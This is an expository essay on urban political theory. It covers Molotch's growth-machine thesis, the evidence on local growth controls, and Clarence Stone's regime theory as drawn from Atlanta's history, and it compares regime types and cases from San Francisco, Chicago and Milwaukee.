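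Molotch had moved some way towards this view himself. In his 1988 essay, he ranked the constraints on local elites, putting the investment decisions of outside corporations first and geography second. He rated the talents of politicians and the strength of popular movements as minor, and thought that New Haven would have been just as good at attracting urban renewal money without Mayor Lee. On this account, local elites dominate their own city but have to adapt to an economy they don't control.

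If a growth machine runs a city, growth controls, the local laws that limit building, should be rare or ineffective. There is some evidence that they are. In *Power to Build*, Warner and Molotch (1995) examined three very different Southern California communities, Santa Barbara, Santa Monica and Riverside, and described how development persisted despite the controls. According to UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Book Describes How Building Regulation Efforts Shape the Environment and Economy*, they wanted to know whether developers were right that controls make housing scarcer and damage the local economy.

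Using data from across the United States, Adua and Lobao (2024), in *Transforming the residential built environment*, found that localities where businesses with an interest in growth took part in government issued more permits for new housing but also had more land-use controls. The controls were themselves associated with more permits. Adua and Lobao conclude that officials often write these laws with enough leeway for building to continue, which lets growth interests look responsible while giving up little. They may well be right, but places under heavy pressure from developers are also the most likely to pass controls, and this alone could produce the same association. Molotch had noticed that towns tend to limit growth after it has happened.

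Land prices suggest otherwise. Fischel (1990), in *Do Growth Controls Matter?*, reviewed the evidence and found that growth controls tend to lower the value of undeveloped land and raise the value of developed land. Buyers would not pay less for an empty lot if the law had no effect. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a control can make a particular field hard to build on while builders move to the next town. Fischel lists wasteful decentralization and longer journeys among the likely harms. His finding also complicates the idea of a united landowning class, because the owner of an empty field and the owner of a finished house have opposite interests in the law.

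Lewis and Neiman found that relatively few Californian cities had passed strict limits on housing, and they thought market forces and state policy probably did more to explain the state's high prices and slow building. That may be changing. Works in Progress' *Growing the growth coalition* says that zoning was nearly costless in most American cities as recently as the 1980s, and that its burdens have since grown and spread to more places. If so, Molotch's claim that virtually every city is a growth machine fit the United States better when he made it than it did later, at least on housing.

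Attempts to apply the thesis outside the United States have also exposed conceptual and empirical limits, as Jonas and Wilson (1999) noted in *The Urban Growth Machine*. The book collects two decades of criticism and includes chapters on Britain, Israel and the European Union. One chapter offers a feminist critique. In another, *Retooling the machine*, Jessop, Peck and Tickell use theories of the state and of economic regulation to explain why city governments had turned from managing services to acting like entrepreneurs.

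The geographer Kevin Cox, who also contributed to the book, had earlier questioned the assumption that investors can easily leave. According to McLaughlin, Cox argued that researchers had studied firms' potential to move rather than their actual moves, and that many firms depend on a particular place more than the theory implies. A technology company in Silicon Valley, for example, needs skilled workers nearby and suffers if they can no longer afford to live there. City officials who understood this could ask more of such a company than they usually dare to.

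Molotch answered his critics in the last chapter of the book. He insisted that the growth machine was a claim about what American city governments do, and that it "robustly and usefully describes reality". The claim holds up well as a description of who is active in local politics and what they want, but the evidence that their activity changes how much a place grows is much weaker.

### Stopping a project

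Molotch expected growth machines to meet resistance, and in 1976 he was cautiously hopeful about it. He listed university towns such as Boulder and Ann Arbor where opponents of growth had won some power, often with the support of professionals whose employers didn't depend on local expansion. He imagined city governments that would try to serve their residents instead of attracting more. But he doubted that volunteers could sustain this kind of politics for long against people with a financial stake in the outcome. In *Tensions in the Growth Machine*, Molotch and Logan later described how capital was responding to local resistance by increasing campaign contributions and having branch managers do more work in local politics.

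Residents sometimes stop projects. The Woodlawn Organization, which represented a poor Black neighborhood in Chicago, blocked a freeway that the city and the University of Chicago had planned along its northern edge. Molotch accepts this case but thinks writers exaggerate how common such successes are, and that concessions are usually part of a growth strategy. Developers who lose locally can also try elsewhere. Domhoff mentions Pittsburgh business leaders who lost a fight over the city's charter in the early twentieth century and took it to the state government.

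San Francisco is the best case for the opponents of growth. According to Domhoff, activists there fought freeways and high-rises with lawsuits, demonstrations and ballot initiatives, and the growth coalition conceded nothing until they had brought it nearly to a standstill on several issues. It then began to meet with them before projects started, and agreed that nonprofit corporations linked to the neighborhoods could build affordable housing. Domhoff offers this as a refutation of Stone's warning that mere opposition can leave a group isolated. It refutes the warning as a general rule, since there would have been no bargain without the obstruction. But the housing also needed organizations that could build and manage it, which the activists could not have created simply by winning lawsuits.

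The same distinction would apply to a data center, a building full of computers that needs a great deal of electricity. Suppose a company wants to build one on farmland at the edge of a county. Under Molotch's theory, we would expect support from the farmer who hopes to sell, the builders, the electric utility and the officials who want the tax revenue. If the finished building will employ few people, local shops and landlords have less to gain than from a factory, so the coalition may be narrower than usual. Neighbors who worry about noise, water or their electricity bills will probably oppose it.

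If the county board refuses permission, the neighbors keep the fields as they are. This is a gain in use value, and it may make the next developer offer better terms. But the company can still apply in the next county, and if both counties draw on the same grid, the neighbors' electricity bills may rise anyway. The refusal also does not give them the money, land or partners to build something they would prefer, such as a clinic.

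## The governing coalition and the case of Atlanta

In Atlanta, residents who had organized against an expressway helped elect Maynard Jackson mayor in 1973. A friendly mayor gave them a chance to shape the city's plans, which people usually don't get just by stopping a road. Yet Jackson came to work with the businessmen he had challenged, and his successor worked with them even more closely. Clarence Stone's *Regime Politics* (1989) follows the city from 1946 to 1988 to explain how this happened, and it became the central book of urban regime theory.

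### What an urban regime consists of

The term predates Stone's work. Norman and Susan Fainstein wrote about city regimes in 1983, focusing mostly on the officials in power and how those officials changed their strategies when residents resisted. Stone took the division of labor between officials and owners from Stephen Elkin's 1987 book, *City and Regime in the American Republic*. Smith credits both works in the 2019 encyclopedia entry *Urban Regime Theory*, but says that Stone's study of Atlanta secured the theory's place in the field.

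Stone defined an urban regime as "the informal arrangements by which public bodies and private interests function together" so that they can make and carry out governing decisions. "Informal" means no charter lists the partners or obliges them to cooperate.

To identify a regime, a researcher has to find its members, its agenda, its resources and its way of cooperating. The members make up the governing coalition, which has to last through more than one project or election. In Atlanta they were the mayor's office, the executives of the big downtown firms and the leaders of the Black middle class. Their agenda was to rebuild the center of the city and to get through racial change without violence. The executives had money, land and prestige, while the Black leaders had votes and a network of churches, colleges and businesses. They cooperated mainly by negotiating in private and by rewarding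 people who went along.

A regime in this sense affects how a city responds to pressures that other cities also face. Stone borrows the idea from Stephen Krasner, a scholar of international relations, who described regimes as standing between basic causes and their outcomes. Stone compares this with psychology, where researchers learned that the response to a stimulus depends on the organism. The decline of the railroads and the spread of the car affected cities across the United States. Those changes limited what Atlanta could do, but they didn't determine whose neighborhoods would be cleared for new roads or who would get the construction contracts.

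The members of an electoral coalition only have to vote the same way on one day and can disagree about nearly everything else, while the members of a governing coalition have to keep contributing for years. In Atlanta the two coalitions partly overlapped, and middle-class Black voters belonged to both. Business executives had few votes of their own but much more influence on what the city did than poorer Black residents, who had many votes.

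This difference can make the concept hard to apply. In *Clarence N. Stone*, a review of the book, Pierre (1991) points out that if the governing coalition means everyone with political power, then anyone with a say belongs to it by definition. A researcher therefore needs a sign of membership that doesn't depend on the result. One possibility is to ask whose refusal to cooperate would stop the coalition's main projects. Atlanta's voters are an unusually clear example, because they rejected a transit system in 1968.

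### Votes, land and the first bargain

In the early 1940s, Georgia's Democratic Party still allowed only white people to vote in its primary, and its nominee almost always won the general election. A special election for Congress in February 1946 had no such primary. According to Southern Changes' *Taking the Fifth* (2012), it was the first congressional election since 1929 in which Black Atlantans could take part, and the district chose Helen Douglas Mankin to fill an unexpired term.

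Federal court rulings then ended the white primary. Georgia had also abolished its poll tax and lowered the voting age to 18, according to the American Historical Association. Black leaders formed the All Citizens Registration Committee under Clarence Bacote, a historian at Atlanta University. In a 51-day drive, they raised the number of registered Black voters from 6,786 to 24,137, more than a quarter of the city's electorate.

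Mayor William Hartsfield now had a reason to negotiate, because he could win by combining Black voters with better-off white ones. Black leaders made the bargain easier by organizing a bloc. In 1949 John Wesley Dobbs, a Republican, and A. T. Walden, a Democrat, became joint chairmen of the Atlanta Negro Voters League, which endorsed candidates in local elections. The city had hired its first eight Black police officers the year before, although it did not let them arrest white people.

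As Stone told Desage and Mercure-Jolette, the downtown executives' first priority was a huge program of reinvestment in land. The Black leaders wanted to end segregation, above all to open land and housing to a growing Black population. The executives didn't favor this, but it mattered less to them than redevelopment. The Black leaders also had aims besides housing, such as the police jobs, on which they could make progress in the meantime. The two groups could trade because each had several aims and cared about some more than others.

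Black leaders also had few better partners. Georgia's county-unit system gave rural counties far more weight in statewide primaries than their populations justified, and politicians like Governor Eugene Talmadge treated segregation as a way of life that they would not discuss. Stone (2015), in *Now and Then*, contrasts them with Atlanta's corporate leaders, who had close ties to Coca-Cola. The company sold its drinks around the world, and its head, Robert Woodruff, worried about how Atlanta would look abroad. The executives also had enough influence in the state to hold the rural politicians in check, so they could be useful partners whether or not they believed in racial equality.

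The early bargain survived a large change in who could vote in city elections. In 1952 Atlanta annexed suburbs that roughly tripled its area and added about 100,000 people, most of them white. The annexation enlarged the tax base and kept many of Hartsfield's natural supporters inside the city, but it also reduced the Black share of the electorate. Black leaders lost some leverage but remained part of the bargain, since Hartsfield still needed their voters to defeat segregationist opponents.

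Urban renewal makes it easier to see who the agreement harmed. The federal Housing Act of 1949 offered cities grants to clear and rebuild areas they judged to be slums. Smith describes how property owners with an interest in downtown worked directly with officials on the proposals. In Atlanta, renewal and the new expressways removed Black neighborhoods close to the business district. Black leaders bargained over where Black families could live afterwards and won land for new housing, especially on the west side. Families who could afford a house there might be better off, but tenants who lost cheap apartments near work usually were not, and tenants had little part in the negotiations.

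### Sit-ins and two transit votes

Hartsfield began calling Atlanta the "city too busy to hate" in 1959. Atlanta Studies' *The Atlanta Way* (2021) connects the slogan with a campaign to attract investment, in which white politicians presented desegregation as good for the economy. They preferred to desegregate gradually, by private agreement.

Black students upset this arrangement in 1960, when they began sit-ins at segregated lunch counters, following the example of students in Greensboro, North Carolina. The protests strained relations between Black and white Atlantans, and between older and younger Black residents. In March 1961 Ivan Allen Jr., the president of the Chamber of Commerce, reached a settlement with older Black leaders. The stores would serve everyone, but only after the city began desegregating its schools that autumn. Many students were furious about the delay. Allen was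 elected mayor later that year with strong Black support, and in 1963 he testified before Congress in favor of a federal law against segregation in hotels and restaurants.

Stone treats these years as a time of stress that the coalition survived, partly because people outside the negotiations had made it harder to do nothing. The stores had refused to integrate until the sit-ins and a boycott began to hurt their trade. The established leaders then had the connections to turn that pressure into an agreement, which the students could not easily have done themselves.

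The transit votes tested how much the executives could achieve without their junior partners. Stone recalls that Rich's department store led the push for a rapid rail system, and the business elite as a whole supported the plan. But the planners had barely consulted Black leaders, many of whom opposed it, and voters rejected it in 1968.

A year later the executives, whom Hunter had called the "power structure", also failed to get their candidate elected to succeed Allen (Emory University, 2003). Sam Massell won instead, with most of the Black vote. The executives still wanted their rail system, and in 1971 the transit authority again asked voters to approve it, on different terms. The authority promised better service to Black neighborhoods, jobs for Black workers and a 15-cent fare, and proposed a sales tax to pay for the system. Black leaders now supported the plan. Voters in Fulton and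 DeKalb counties approved it, though only narrowly in Fulton, which contains most of the city.

The executives had about the same money and expertise in both years, so the comparison suggests that Black leaders' cooperation made the difference. The tax, the fare and the mayor had also changed, so it isn't a clean experiment. But the authority changed the terms largely to win the support it had lacked in 1968. If members of the governing coalition are those whose refusal could stop a major project, the Black leaders were members and not just voters the coalition had to please at election time.

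### Maynard Jackson and the business elite

The 1970 census found that Atlanta had a Black majority. In 1973 Jackson, a lawyer who had been Massell's vice mayor, defeated him and became the city's first Black mayor. He did not owe his victory to the downtown executives. According to Larry Keating, as reported by Atlanta Studies, Jackson first tried to govern with a new coalition of liberal white residents and Black residents of several classes. Many of the white supporters came from neighborhoods that had organized to keep expressways out. Jackson opposed the roads, and he gave residents a regular part in city planning through neighborhood planning units.

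In 1974 Harold Brockey, chairman of Rich's and head of the downtown business association, sent Jackson a letter about business leaders' complaints. It warned that some firms might leave and said that executives thought the mayor was hostile to white people. The letter reached the newspapers. Jackson could not solve this problem by winning elections, because the stands that made him popular with voters alienated the people whose investment the city wanted.

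Jackson's greatest success was at the airport. The city owned it and was about to build an enormous new terminal, which airlines, banks and hotels badly wanted. Jackson insisted that minority-owned firms get about a quarter of the contract work, mostly through joint ventures with established white firms, and made it clear that he would rather delay the terminal than give way. The white firms accepted his terms, and the terminal opened in 1980. Jackson also put a Black commissioner in charge of the police and threatened to move city deposits out of banks that kept their boards all white.

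In each of these cases Jackson controlled something the other side needed. The city awarded the airport contracts, appointed the police leadership and chose where to keep its money. He could therefore achieve much by refusing to cooperate, even without new partners. Minority contracting also lasted because it fitted how the regime usually worked. It gave Black business owners a stake in development, and white contractors came to tolerate it. It greatly changed who shared the gains from building but changed little about what the city built.

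Jackson could not sustain an agenda in which neighborhoods and poorer residents had a leading part. The neighborhood groups had volunteers, votes and experience in stopping roads, but they could not finance large-scale housing or employ many people. They looked to city hall for staff and money, while city hall itself needed partners. Their members also wanted different things. A white couple restoring an old house might care most about traffic and zoning, while tenants in public housing needed jobs and repairs. Jackson's middle-class Black supporters had business ties that predated his administration.

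The neighborhoods and the mayor had successes, and stopping expressways mattered a great deal to the people who lived in their path. But these successes did not give them the capacity to govern. In Pierre's summary of Stone's view, Jackson's bold plans failed largely because of tacit opposition from the business elite and the white middle class. Nobody had to defeat his program in a vote, since people who controlled much of what it required could simply fail to help.

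In 1977 Jackson dismissed more than nine hundred striking sanitation workers, most of them Black, although he had sided with the same union as vice mayor in 1970. The Chamber of Commerce and many established Black leaders supported him against the union. Jackson said that "Atlanta can't prosper without city hall and business 'in bed' together," according to a Virginia Quarterly Review piece on Ronald Bayor's history of race in the city.

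This may have been less of a conversion under pressure than it appears. The city was short of money, so a mayor with different allies might also have refused the raise. Jackson was also never simply the candidate of the poor. Brooks, in a dissertation on the city's Black mayors, argues that Jackson and Andrew Young both favored an elite Black vision of Atlanta and did little about the everyday struggles of most Black residents. If she is right, Jackson's position changed less than the usual story suggests. The airport contracts, which helped people who already owned firms, support her reading, but his early efforts on neighborhood planning are harder to reconcile with it.

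### Andrew Young's partnership

Young, a former close aide to Martin Luther King Jr. and former American ambassador to the United Nations, won the 1981 election. Many business leaders had backed his white opponent, so he owed them nothing, but he set out at once to repair relations with them. "Politics doesn't control the world. Money does," he said, in a remark Pierre takes from Stone's book. Young described his job as seeing that "whites get some of the power and blacks get some of the money."

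He relied on partnerships between the city and private investors, and much of the work went through development agencies that voters could not easily influence. He also supported a parkway to Jimmy Carter's presidential library, on land that the state had cleared for an expressway before residents stopped it. Some of the same neighborhoods fought this road too and eventually won changes to it, but after 1981 they were again opposing a mayor's plans instead of helping to make them.

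Young won re-election in a landslide in 1985. Jackson, whom the charter had barred from a third consecutive term, returned to office in 1989, also in a landslide. *Electoral Change and Regime Maintenance* suggests that by this time the two men's electoral coalition was about as stable as the governing regime. This complicates the contrast between changeable voters and lasting governing partners. That contrast had been sharpest between 1969 and 1973, when Atlanta twice elected mayors whom the business elite had not chosen.

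Stone counts the period from Hartsfield to Young as a single regime. He reasons that the core members and their way of cooperating stayed the same, even though the influence of the Black partners "expanded enormously". Pierre finds this hard to accept after so much change in ten or fifteen years, and considers the explanation of change a weak point of the book. The count depends largely on how one defines a regime. If the definition includes the partners' relative influence, the coalition that bargained for eight police officers was a different regime from the one that shared out a quarter of the airport contracts. Stone's definition does make his claim testable, because he would have had to call it a new regime if Jackson and the neighborhoods had governed for a decade without the downtown executives.

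### Why the partners stayed together

The partners in Atlanta had little ideology in common, and some of them had grown up on opposite sides of legal segregation. Like any group with a shared goal, they also faced the problem of free riding. A rebuilt downtown benefits every property owner there, including those who contributed nothing, so each has a reason to let the others do the work. A minister or a shopkeeper who would like a peaceful city but has other things to do has the same reason to leave the work to others.

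Small opportunities helped to solve this problem because the coalition could give them selectively. A contractor got a share of a city job, a college graduate got a post in city management that no Black applicant could have held ten years earlier, and a community group got money for its building. None of them had to care much about office towers. Stone describes such benefits as by-products of the main policy, though they could be valuable in themselves. Because they came one at a time and usually through personal contacts, they gave people a reason to stay on good terms with the coalition and little reason to combine against it.

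Staying outside the coalition therefore made it harder to get things done, even for someone whom nobody threatened. Suppose a pastor wanted to open a job-training center. He would need a grant, some publicity, an expert or two, and a few respected names on the letterhead. In Atlanta, looking for any of these led him to the business elite or somebody who worked with it. Stone told Desage and Mercure-Jolette that this gave business a kind of gravitational pull, and that the prevailing rule was to "go along to get along". Cooperating would make sense for the pastor's center, but if a hundred others did the same, hardly anyone would be left to organize a different coalition. A coalition that occupies the organizing position thus gains the preemptive power that Stone wrote about.

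The partners also saved effort by dealing with people they knew. Economists call the trouble of finding partners, agreeing on terms and checking that everyone keeps to them "transaction costs". When Allen negotiated over the lunch counters, he could talk to men who had dealt with city hall for more than ten years. Each side knew roughly what the other could deliver and who could speak for whom. A new alliance would have had to learn this during its first serious quarrel. The partners eventually came to value the relationship for its own sake. They were proud that Atlanta had avoided the violence of other Southern cities, and this made them more willing to compromise the next time.

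Business had another advantage in its ability to organize itself. Companies in a city are often rivals, and a chamber of commerce has to listen to car dealers as well as banks. Downtown executives had their own organization, Central Atlanta Progress, which promoted redevelopment and kept the more varied interests in the Chamber of Commerce in the background. The executives expected rising managers and newcomers to take their turn in civic posts, and they agreed that nobody should ask firms for anything that endangered profits. Pierre stresses that the resulting network could bring together officeholders who might otherwise have had competing plans.

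Black leaders needed unity too, because a divided vote would have given them little leverage with a stronger partner. Segregation had forced Black Atlantans to build separate institutions, and these later gave their leaders an independent base. The two groups were unequal, but each had something the other couldn't easily get elsewhere. Hochschild finds the same mutual need between mayors and voters, and between business leaders and even an insurgent mayor.

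The arrangement was much better at building than at reducing poverty. According to the publisher's summary of the book, reproduced by Powell's, Atlanta's poverty rate was second only to that of Newark, New Jersey, despite its ambitious redevelopment. Stone attributes this partly to the coalition's narrow view of the city. Business dominated the organizations that represented civil society, and a few people made decisions in private, where they could use selective rewards to head off criticism. This let the leaders go on believing that growth would help everyone. The poverty rate shows that forty years of successful cooperation had not solved the problem, but it does not by itself prove that the regime made people poorer, because it also depends on where the city's boundaries lie and who moves to the suburbs.

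### What the evidence can support

Stone used archives and interviews with political and business leaders of different periods. He took his approach from the historical sociologist Philip Abrams, who studied how people's actions create a structure that then shapes what they can do next. Stone therefore followed the coalition through the moments when it might have broken up. Desage and Mercure-Jolette complain that he says little about his methods and their limits, although the book has an appendix on them.

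The study's great strength is the long period it covers, which let Stone compare the coalition before and after Black voters entered it, after the annexation, and again after the city's majority changed. A researcher who looked only at the 1973 election would have seen the business elite lose power, and one who looked only at 1985 might have concluded that it never had. If elections had determined who governed, Stone should have found that new partners joined the coalition in the mid-1970s and stayed.

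Stone's evidence is weaker on what else might have worked. He insists that Atlanta's history could have gone differently, but he could not observe an Atlanta in which Jackson received federal money for neighborhoods or found a union with capital to invest. Pierre calls the city a deviant case in most respects because of its racial division and rapid growth. Stone himself told Desage and Mercure-Jolette that its business elite was unusually cohesive and had unusual influence with the governor. Atlanta is a good case for studying how a regime works, but it can't show how many cities have one. Even there, the coalition weakened over time. In *The Atlanta Experience Re‐examined*, Stone (2001) found that it faltered when it had to set goals for new problems.

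Dowding thinks the regime idea is best at explaining why governing coalitions stay alike when the voters behind them differ, and Atlanta is a good case for studying this. Hartsfield depended on affluent white voters and a Black minority, while Jackson and Young depended on a Black majority. All three wanted to get large things done, and the people who controlled the resources for doing so had changed much less than the voters had. Dowding warns that as scholars add types of regime, they describe more and explain less. He would rather break regimes down into the conditions that make collective action possible and study those. Small opportunities and the effort saved by relying on old relationships are good examples, because researchers can look for them even in a city without a regime.

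### Whether business was simply in charge

Domhoff admires Stone's research on Atlanta but thinks Stone's theory understates what the research found. Atlanta's officials saw no good alternative to the landowners and their corporate allies. If that is the usual situation, he argues, a theory should start from it rather than present business as one of several partners a mayor might choose. He quotes Alan Altshuler and David Luberoff, who wrote that in Stone's own account "the business partners are clearly dominant".

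Domhoff also objects that Stone takes the weakness of American city governments as given. In his view, business-led reformers helped to make them weak between 1890 and 1920 by changing city charters to reduce the influence of working-class and socialist voters. Atlanta adopted some of this program in the 1930s. If so, a mayor's dependence on business is partly a result of limits that earlier businessmen helped to place on the office, rather than inherent in it.

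In a 2005 paper that Domhoff quotes, Stone replies that a regime is less a form of domination than "one form of empowerment, 'power to,' crowding out others". He doesn't dispute that business was the senior partner, only that it governed by giving orders. The executives lost the transit vote in 1968 and the mayoralty in 1969, and they had to accept Jackson's terms at the airport. They kept their position by making new agreements with Black leaders, which required larger concessions over the years. They presumably would not have made those concessions if they could have governed by command.

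Domhoff can answer that a dominant group doesn't need to win every time, and that none of these agreements changed the understanding that protected investors' profits. He seems right about the ranking of the partners, and the difference between domination and crowding out would hardly have mattered to the families who lost their homes to expressways. But dominance alone does not explain why the executives got their way in some years and not in others. Explaining that requires knowing what they lacked at the time and who could supply it. In 1968 they needed Black votes for a railroad, and a few years later they needed a terminal on city-owned land.

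## Matching resources to the difficulty of an agenda

Atlanta's executives and Black leaders could together get a rail system built, but a serious campaign against poverty would have required much more than their combined resources. In 1993 Stone generalized the point, arguing that a governing coalition is viable only if it can mobilize "resources commensurate with its main policy agenda". The resources must also be of the right kind, since bankers and builders with more than enough money for a stadium may still lack what is needed to change how children learn to read.

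A coalition's resources must match the difficulty of its agenda because private partners take part mostly to get something done. They leave a coalition that can't deliver it, and somebody can then form a different coalition from the same people. But one defeat doesn't necessarily drive them away. Atlanta's executives stayed after voters rejected the rail plan in 1968, presumably because they still expected to get it.

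A mayor therefore can't put an agenda into practice just by enacting it. The mayor also has to find partners who can carry it out and give them reasons to keep working together.

### Four kinds of agenda

Stone applied the condition to four types of regime, ranked by the difficulty of their agendas. Research on American cities had documented three well, but the fourth was partly hypothetical. He described all four as simplifications.

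A maintenance regime provides routine services and tries to change nothing important. It needs tax revenue and the voters' approval every few years. Low taxes are usually popular, and nobody has to organize much. More cities once had such regimes, and Stone argues that they declined because the rewards are as small as the demands. An ambitious mayor gets no chance to build a reputation, and a store owner in a failing downtown gets no help.

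A development regime changes how people use land, in order to promote growth or reverse decline. Stone's example is Mayor Lee's coalition in New Haven. Officials clear land, put up public buildings and offer subsidies, and investors commit their money once they believe the area will change. This takes legal authority, especially eminent domain (the government's power to take private land in return for compensation), as well as private capital, expertise and public funds. Voters only have to refrain from defeating the mayor or the project. Because they might not, officials often assign development to agencies that voters can't easily influence. Mayors also tend to associate themselves more with announcing plans than with carrying them out. Some still lose votes over development, as Kevin White did in Boston.

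A middle-class progressive regime tries to get more for residents out of development. It may demand affordable housing, historic preservation, affirmative action, or payments from developers for social purposes. The city has to allow enough building for these demands to produce anything, and judge how much it can ask before investors leave. The regime needs everything a development regime needs, plus an attentive electorate that understands the tradeoffs. Most American cities with such regimes have large middle classes. Stone connects this with weak local parties, which leave much of the organizing to volunteers with professional skills.

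The last type, lower-class opportunity expansion, would offer better education, job training and transportation, and more chances to own a home or a business. Stone avoided the word "redistribution" because he thought that a more skilled workforce could benefit the whole community. Employers would have to offer decent jobs to people who finished their training, and young people with good reason to distrust such promises would have to believe them. Nobody's expectations change unless the jobs exist, and employers withdraw if few people take them. Whole neighborhoods would have to see that the opportunities were real, so a handful of scholarships would not be enough. Stone saw hints of such a regime in BUILD, a community organization that had won a place in Baltimore's governing coalition.

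| Type of regime | Task | Main resources | Demands on elites | Demands on the public | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Deliver routine services | Tax revenue, ordinary administration | Few | Occasional approval at elections | The city declines and the coalition has no means of responding |
| Development | Change land use | Eminent domain, private investment, expertise, business contacts, subsidies | A small number must coordinate, mostly voluntarily | Stay passive | Voters reject a project or its sponsor, or investors lose confidence |
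| Middle-class progressive | Regulate development for social and environmental ends | All of the above, plus organizations that inform and involve citizens | Coordinate and accept regulation | Stay informed and active | Investors leave, or supporters lose interest |
| Lower-class opportunity expansion | Widen access to education, work and ownership | All of the above, plus mass involvement and probably outside funding | Change hiring, training and lending | Take part in large numbers and use the new opportunities | Too few opportunities appear, or too few people use them |

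Stone also presented the condition as a graph. The horizontal axis lists the four tasks from least to most challenging, and the vertical axis shows four increasing levels of resources. Each harder task requires the next level of resources, so the viable combinations run diagonally from the bottom left to the top right. A coalition that attempts mass mobilization with only enough resources for routine services falls well below that diagonal.

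The graph is useful for ranking the tasks, but it has no units, and a researcher can't add up a coalition's resources to find its height on the vertical axis. A large surplus of investment capital would not make up for parents' distrust of a training program.

### Why offices are easier to build than schools are to reform

In New Haven, redevelopment could go ahead once a few people agreed on the project, even if they agreed on little else. School reform depends on thousands of teachers, parents and pupils, and an agreement among the people at the top doesn't change what happens in a classroom.

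Redevelopment also consists of separate projects. If neighbors block one building, the coalition can alter the plan or propose another. Each project brings contracts and fees that partners can divide, even across racial or ideological lines, and some of the profits may return to politicians as campaign money. Better reading scores are harder to divide. They also take years to achieve and may not appear until after the mayor who paid for them has left office, while a mayor can take credit for a new convention center even if it never benefits the city as a whole.

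This helps explain why Baltimore spent years converting its harbor for conventions and tourists while it neglected its schools. The decline of manufacturing did not require that choice and, if anything, gave the city a stronger reason to invest in education. Stone quotes Machiavelli's observation that people who did well under an old order oppose a new one, while those likely to benefit defend it only halfheartedly because they don't believe in it until they have experienced it. This problem is much greater for a training program than for an office tower, because the tower's builders collect their fees long before anyone knows whether the project was worthwhile.

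Affluent suburbs complicate the ranking. Stone observes that they often make education their top priority easily. Parents already meet through the schools, the tax base is large, and children have reason to expect that studying will benefit them. A manager who focuses on profits at a downtown office may care mainly about schools at home. The difficulty of an agenda therefore depends on who lives in a place and what they already have, so a task at the far right of Stone's graph in one community may be near the left in another. His ranking is most useful for poor and divided cities, the places he was writing about. The eleven-city study of school reform later better tested how such cities fared.

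### Kalamazoo and San Francisco

Stone cites Kalamazoo's referendum veto, which Heywood Sanders described in 1987, as a reminder that activist programs can lose. A development regime needs the public to stay passive, but it can't count on this where voters can decide on its plans directly. The opponents needed only a majority on one day, not capital or a lasting organization. A veto like this leaves a city's routine services in place but does nothing about any decline that prompted the program.

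The same agenda may therefore be harder to carry out in one state than in another. Clark (2001) based the typology in *Six Urban Regime Types* partly on such legal differences, such as whether state law permits or requires referendums on development and whether cities must sign contracts with subsidized businesses stating what those businesses owe in return.

San Francisco's voters used the ballot more persistently. In 1986 they passed Proposition M, which sharply limited the office space the city could approve each year. The following year they elected Art Agnos, a mayor with progressive support, but he lost re-election in 1991. Stone treats San Francisco as a progressive city in which the referendum was central to regulation, so that the coalition depended directly on mass support.

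The political scientist Richard DeLeon, whose work Stone was drawing on, came to a less encouraging conclusion in *Left Coast City* (1992). He described three kinds of left-wing politics in San Francisco. Liberals cared most about redistribution, environmentalists about the quality of life, and populists about neighborhood control. They could agree on restraining downtown growth but not on what should replace it. DeLeon called the result an "antiregime" because it was much better at blocking business plans than at carrying out an agenda of its own. The neighborhood nonprofits that built affordable housing were a partial exception.

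San Francisco does not fit easily into Stone's scheme, which ranks agendas by how much they try to accomplish and has no place for a coalition whose main achievement is stopping development. Such a coalition needs less than a progressive regime because it can do without private capital, but it can't rely on a passive public as a maintenance regime can. It may last for years if enough people turn out to vote against development. The viability condition, that resources must match the agenda, still holds because the coalition had enough resources to stop office towers, but Agnos had the harder job of governing with the same supporters.

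### Chicago and Milwaukee

Harold Washington, Chicago's first Black mayor, took office in 1983 with the backing of an exceptional grassroots movement. Stone mentions his administration as one that moved towards expanding opportunities for poorer residents. It wanted to create jobs in the neighborhoods and protect factories that developers were converting into shops and apartments. These goals went against the city's long history of focusing on downtown. *Critical Junctures, Long-Term Processes* (2009), by the political scientist Joel Rast, compares Chicago with Milwaukee between 1945 and 1980. Both cities formed development partnerships after the war, but Chicago concentrated on downtown and Milwaukee on manufacturing. Both strategies became entrenched, Chicago's more firmly.

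Washington's first three years are poor evidence of how hard it is to govern against business, although he is often used as an example of it. He didn't fully control the government in those years, because twenty-nine of the fifty city council members opposed him and blocked his appointments. Special elections in 1986 gave him a working majority, but he died in November 1987. That period was too short to show whether he could have assembled the employers, money and mass involvement that Stone thought necessary. A zoning district reserved for manufacturing, which his administration had worked on, did pass the year after his death. It was a modest measure that needed legal authority and the support of some local manufacturers and neighborhood groups, which is roughly what Washington's side had.

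Milwaukee fits regime theory less easily. Frank Zeidler, a Socialist, was mayor from 1948 to 1960, and Rast has described the city in those years as having no regime. This is compatible with his finding that Milwaukee had a development partnership if a partnership can be too narrow or too weak to govern with. According to a review in Shepherd Express, a Milwaukee newspaper, Socialists were mayors for all but 12 of the years between 1910 and 1960, although the city never had a Socialist majority. Zeidler's voters had not agreed to a Socialist program, and he had no reason to expect business to help him with one.

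Zeidler nevertheless carried out a large and controversial annexation policy. According to WUWM's *The Milwaukee Socialists*, he saw the suburbs as a way for privileged people to work or own businesses in Milwaukee without paying its taxes, and he tried to annex as much of the surrounding land as he could. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Zeidler, Frank (1912–2006)* says he nearly doubled the city's size despite strong opposition from local interests. His other main commitment, civil rights, met equally strong opposition, and basic civil rights came only after he left office.

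The contrast fits the idea that resources have to match the task. Annexation depended largely on law, a determined staff, and landowners at the edge of the city who wanted its services. Civil rights required employers, landlords and white residents to change their behavior, which city hall could not do for them. Even annexation was vulnerable to changes in the law. The *Milwaukee Journal* reported the voiding of two annexations in 1951, and in 1955 the state legislature made it easier for a neighboring town to incorporate and so avoid annexation.

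Zeidler's record still weakens Stone's claim that holding office lets people do relatively little. As mayor, he doubled the city's territory without a governing coalition, which goes beyond routine service delivery. Stone's claim seems right for goals that depend on private investment or changes in private behavior, but too strong for goals within the government's own legal authority.

### Whether sorting regimes into types explains them

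Elkin's 1987 book instead grouped American cities' regimes by period and region. In his pluralist type, found in older cities in the 1950s and early 1960s, politicians and downtown interests built a land-use alliance while bargaining with many other groups. The federalist type appeared in these cities when new federal programs gave money and standing to groups that the earlier alliance had largely ignored. Dallas was his main example of the entrepreneurial type, in which businessmen backed slates of candidates, professional managers ran the city, and elections interfered little with either group.

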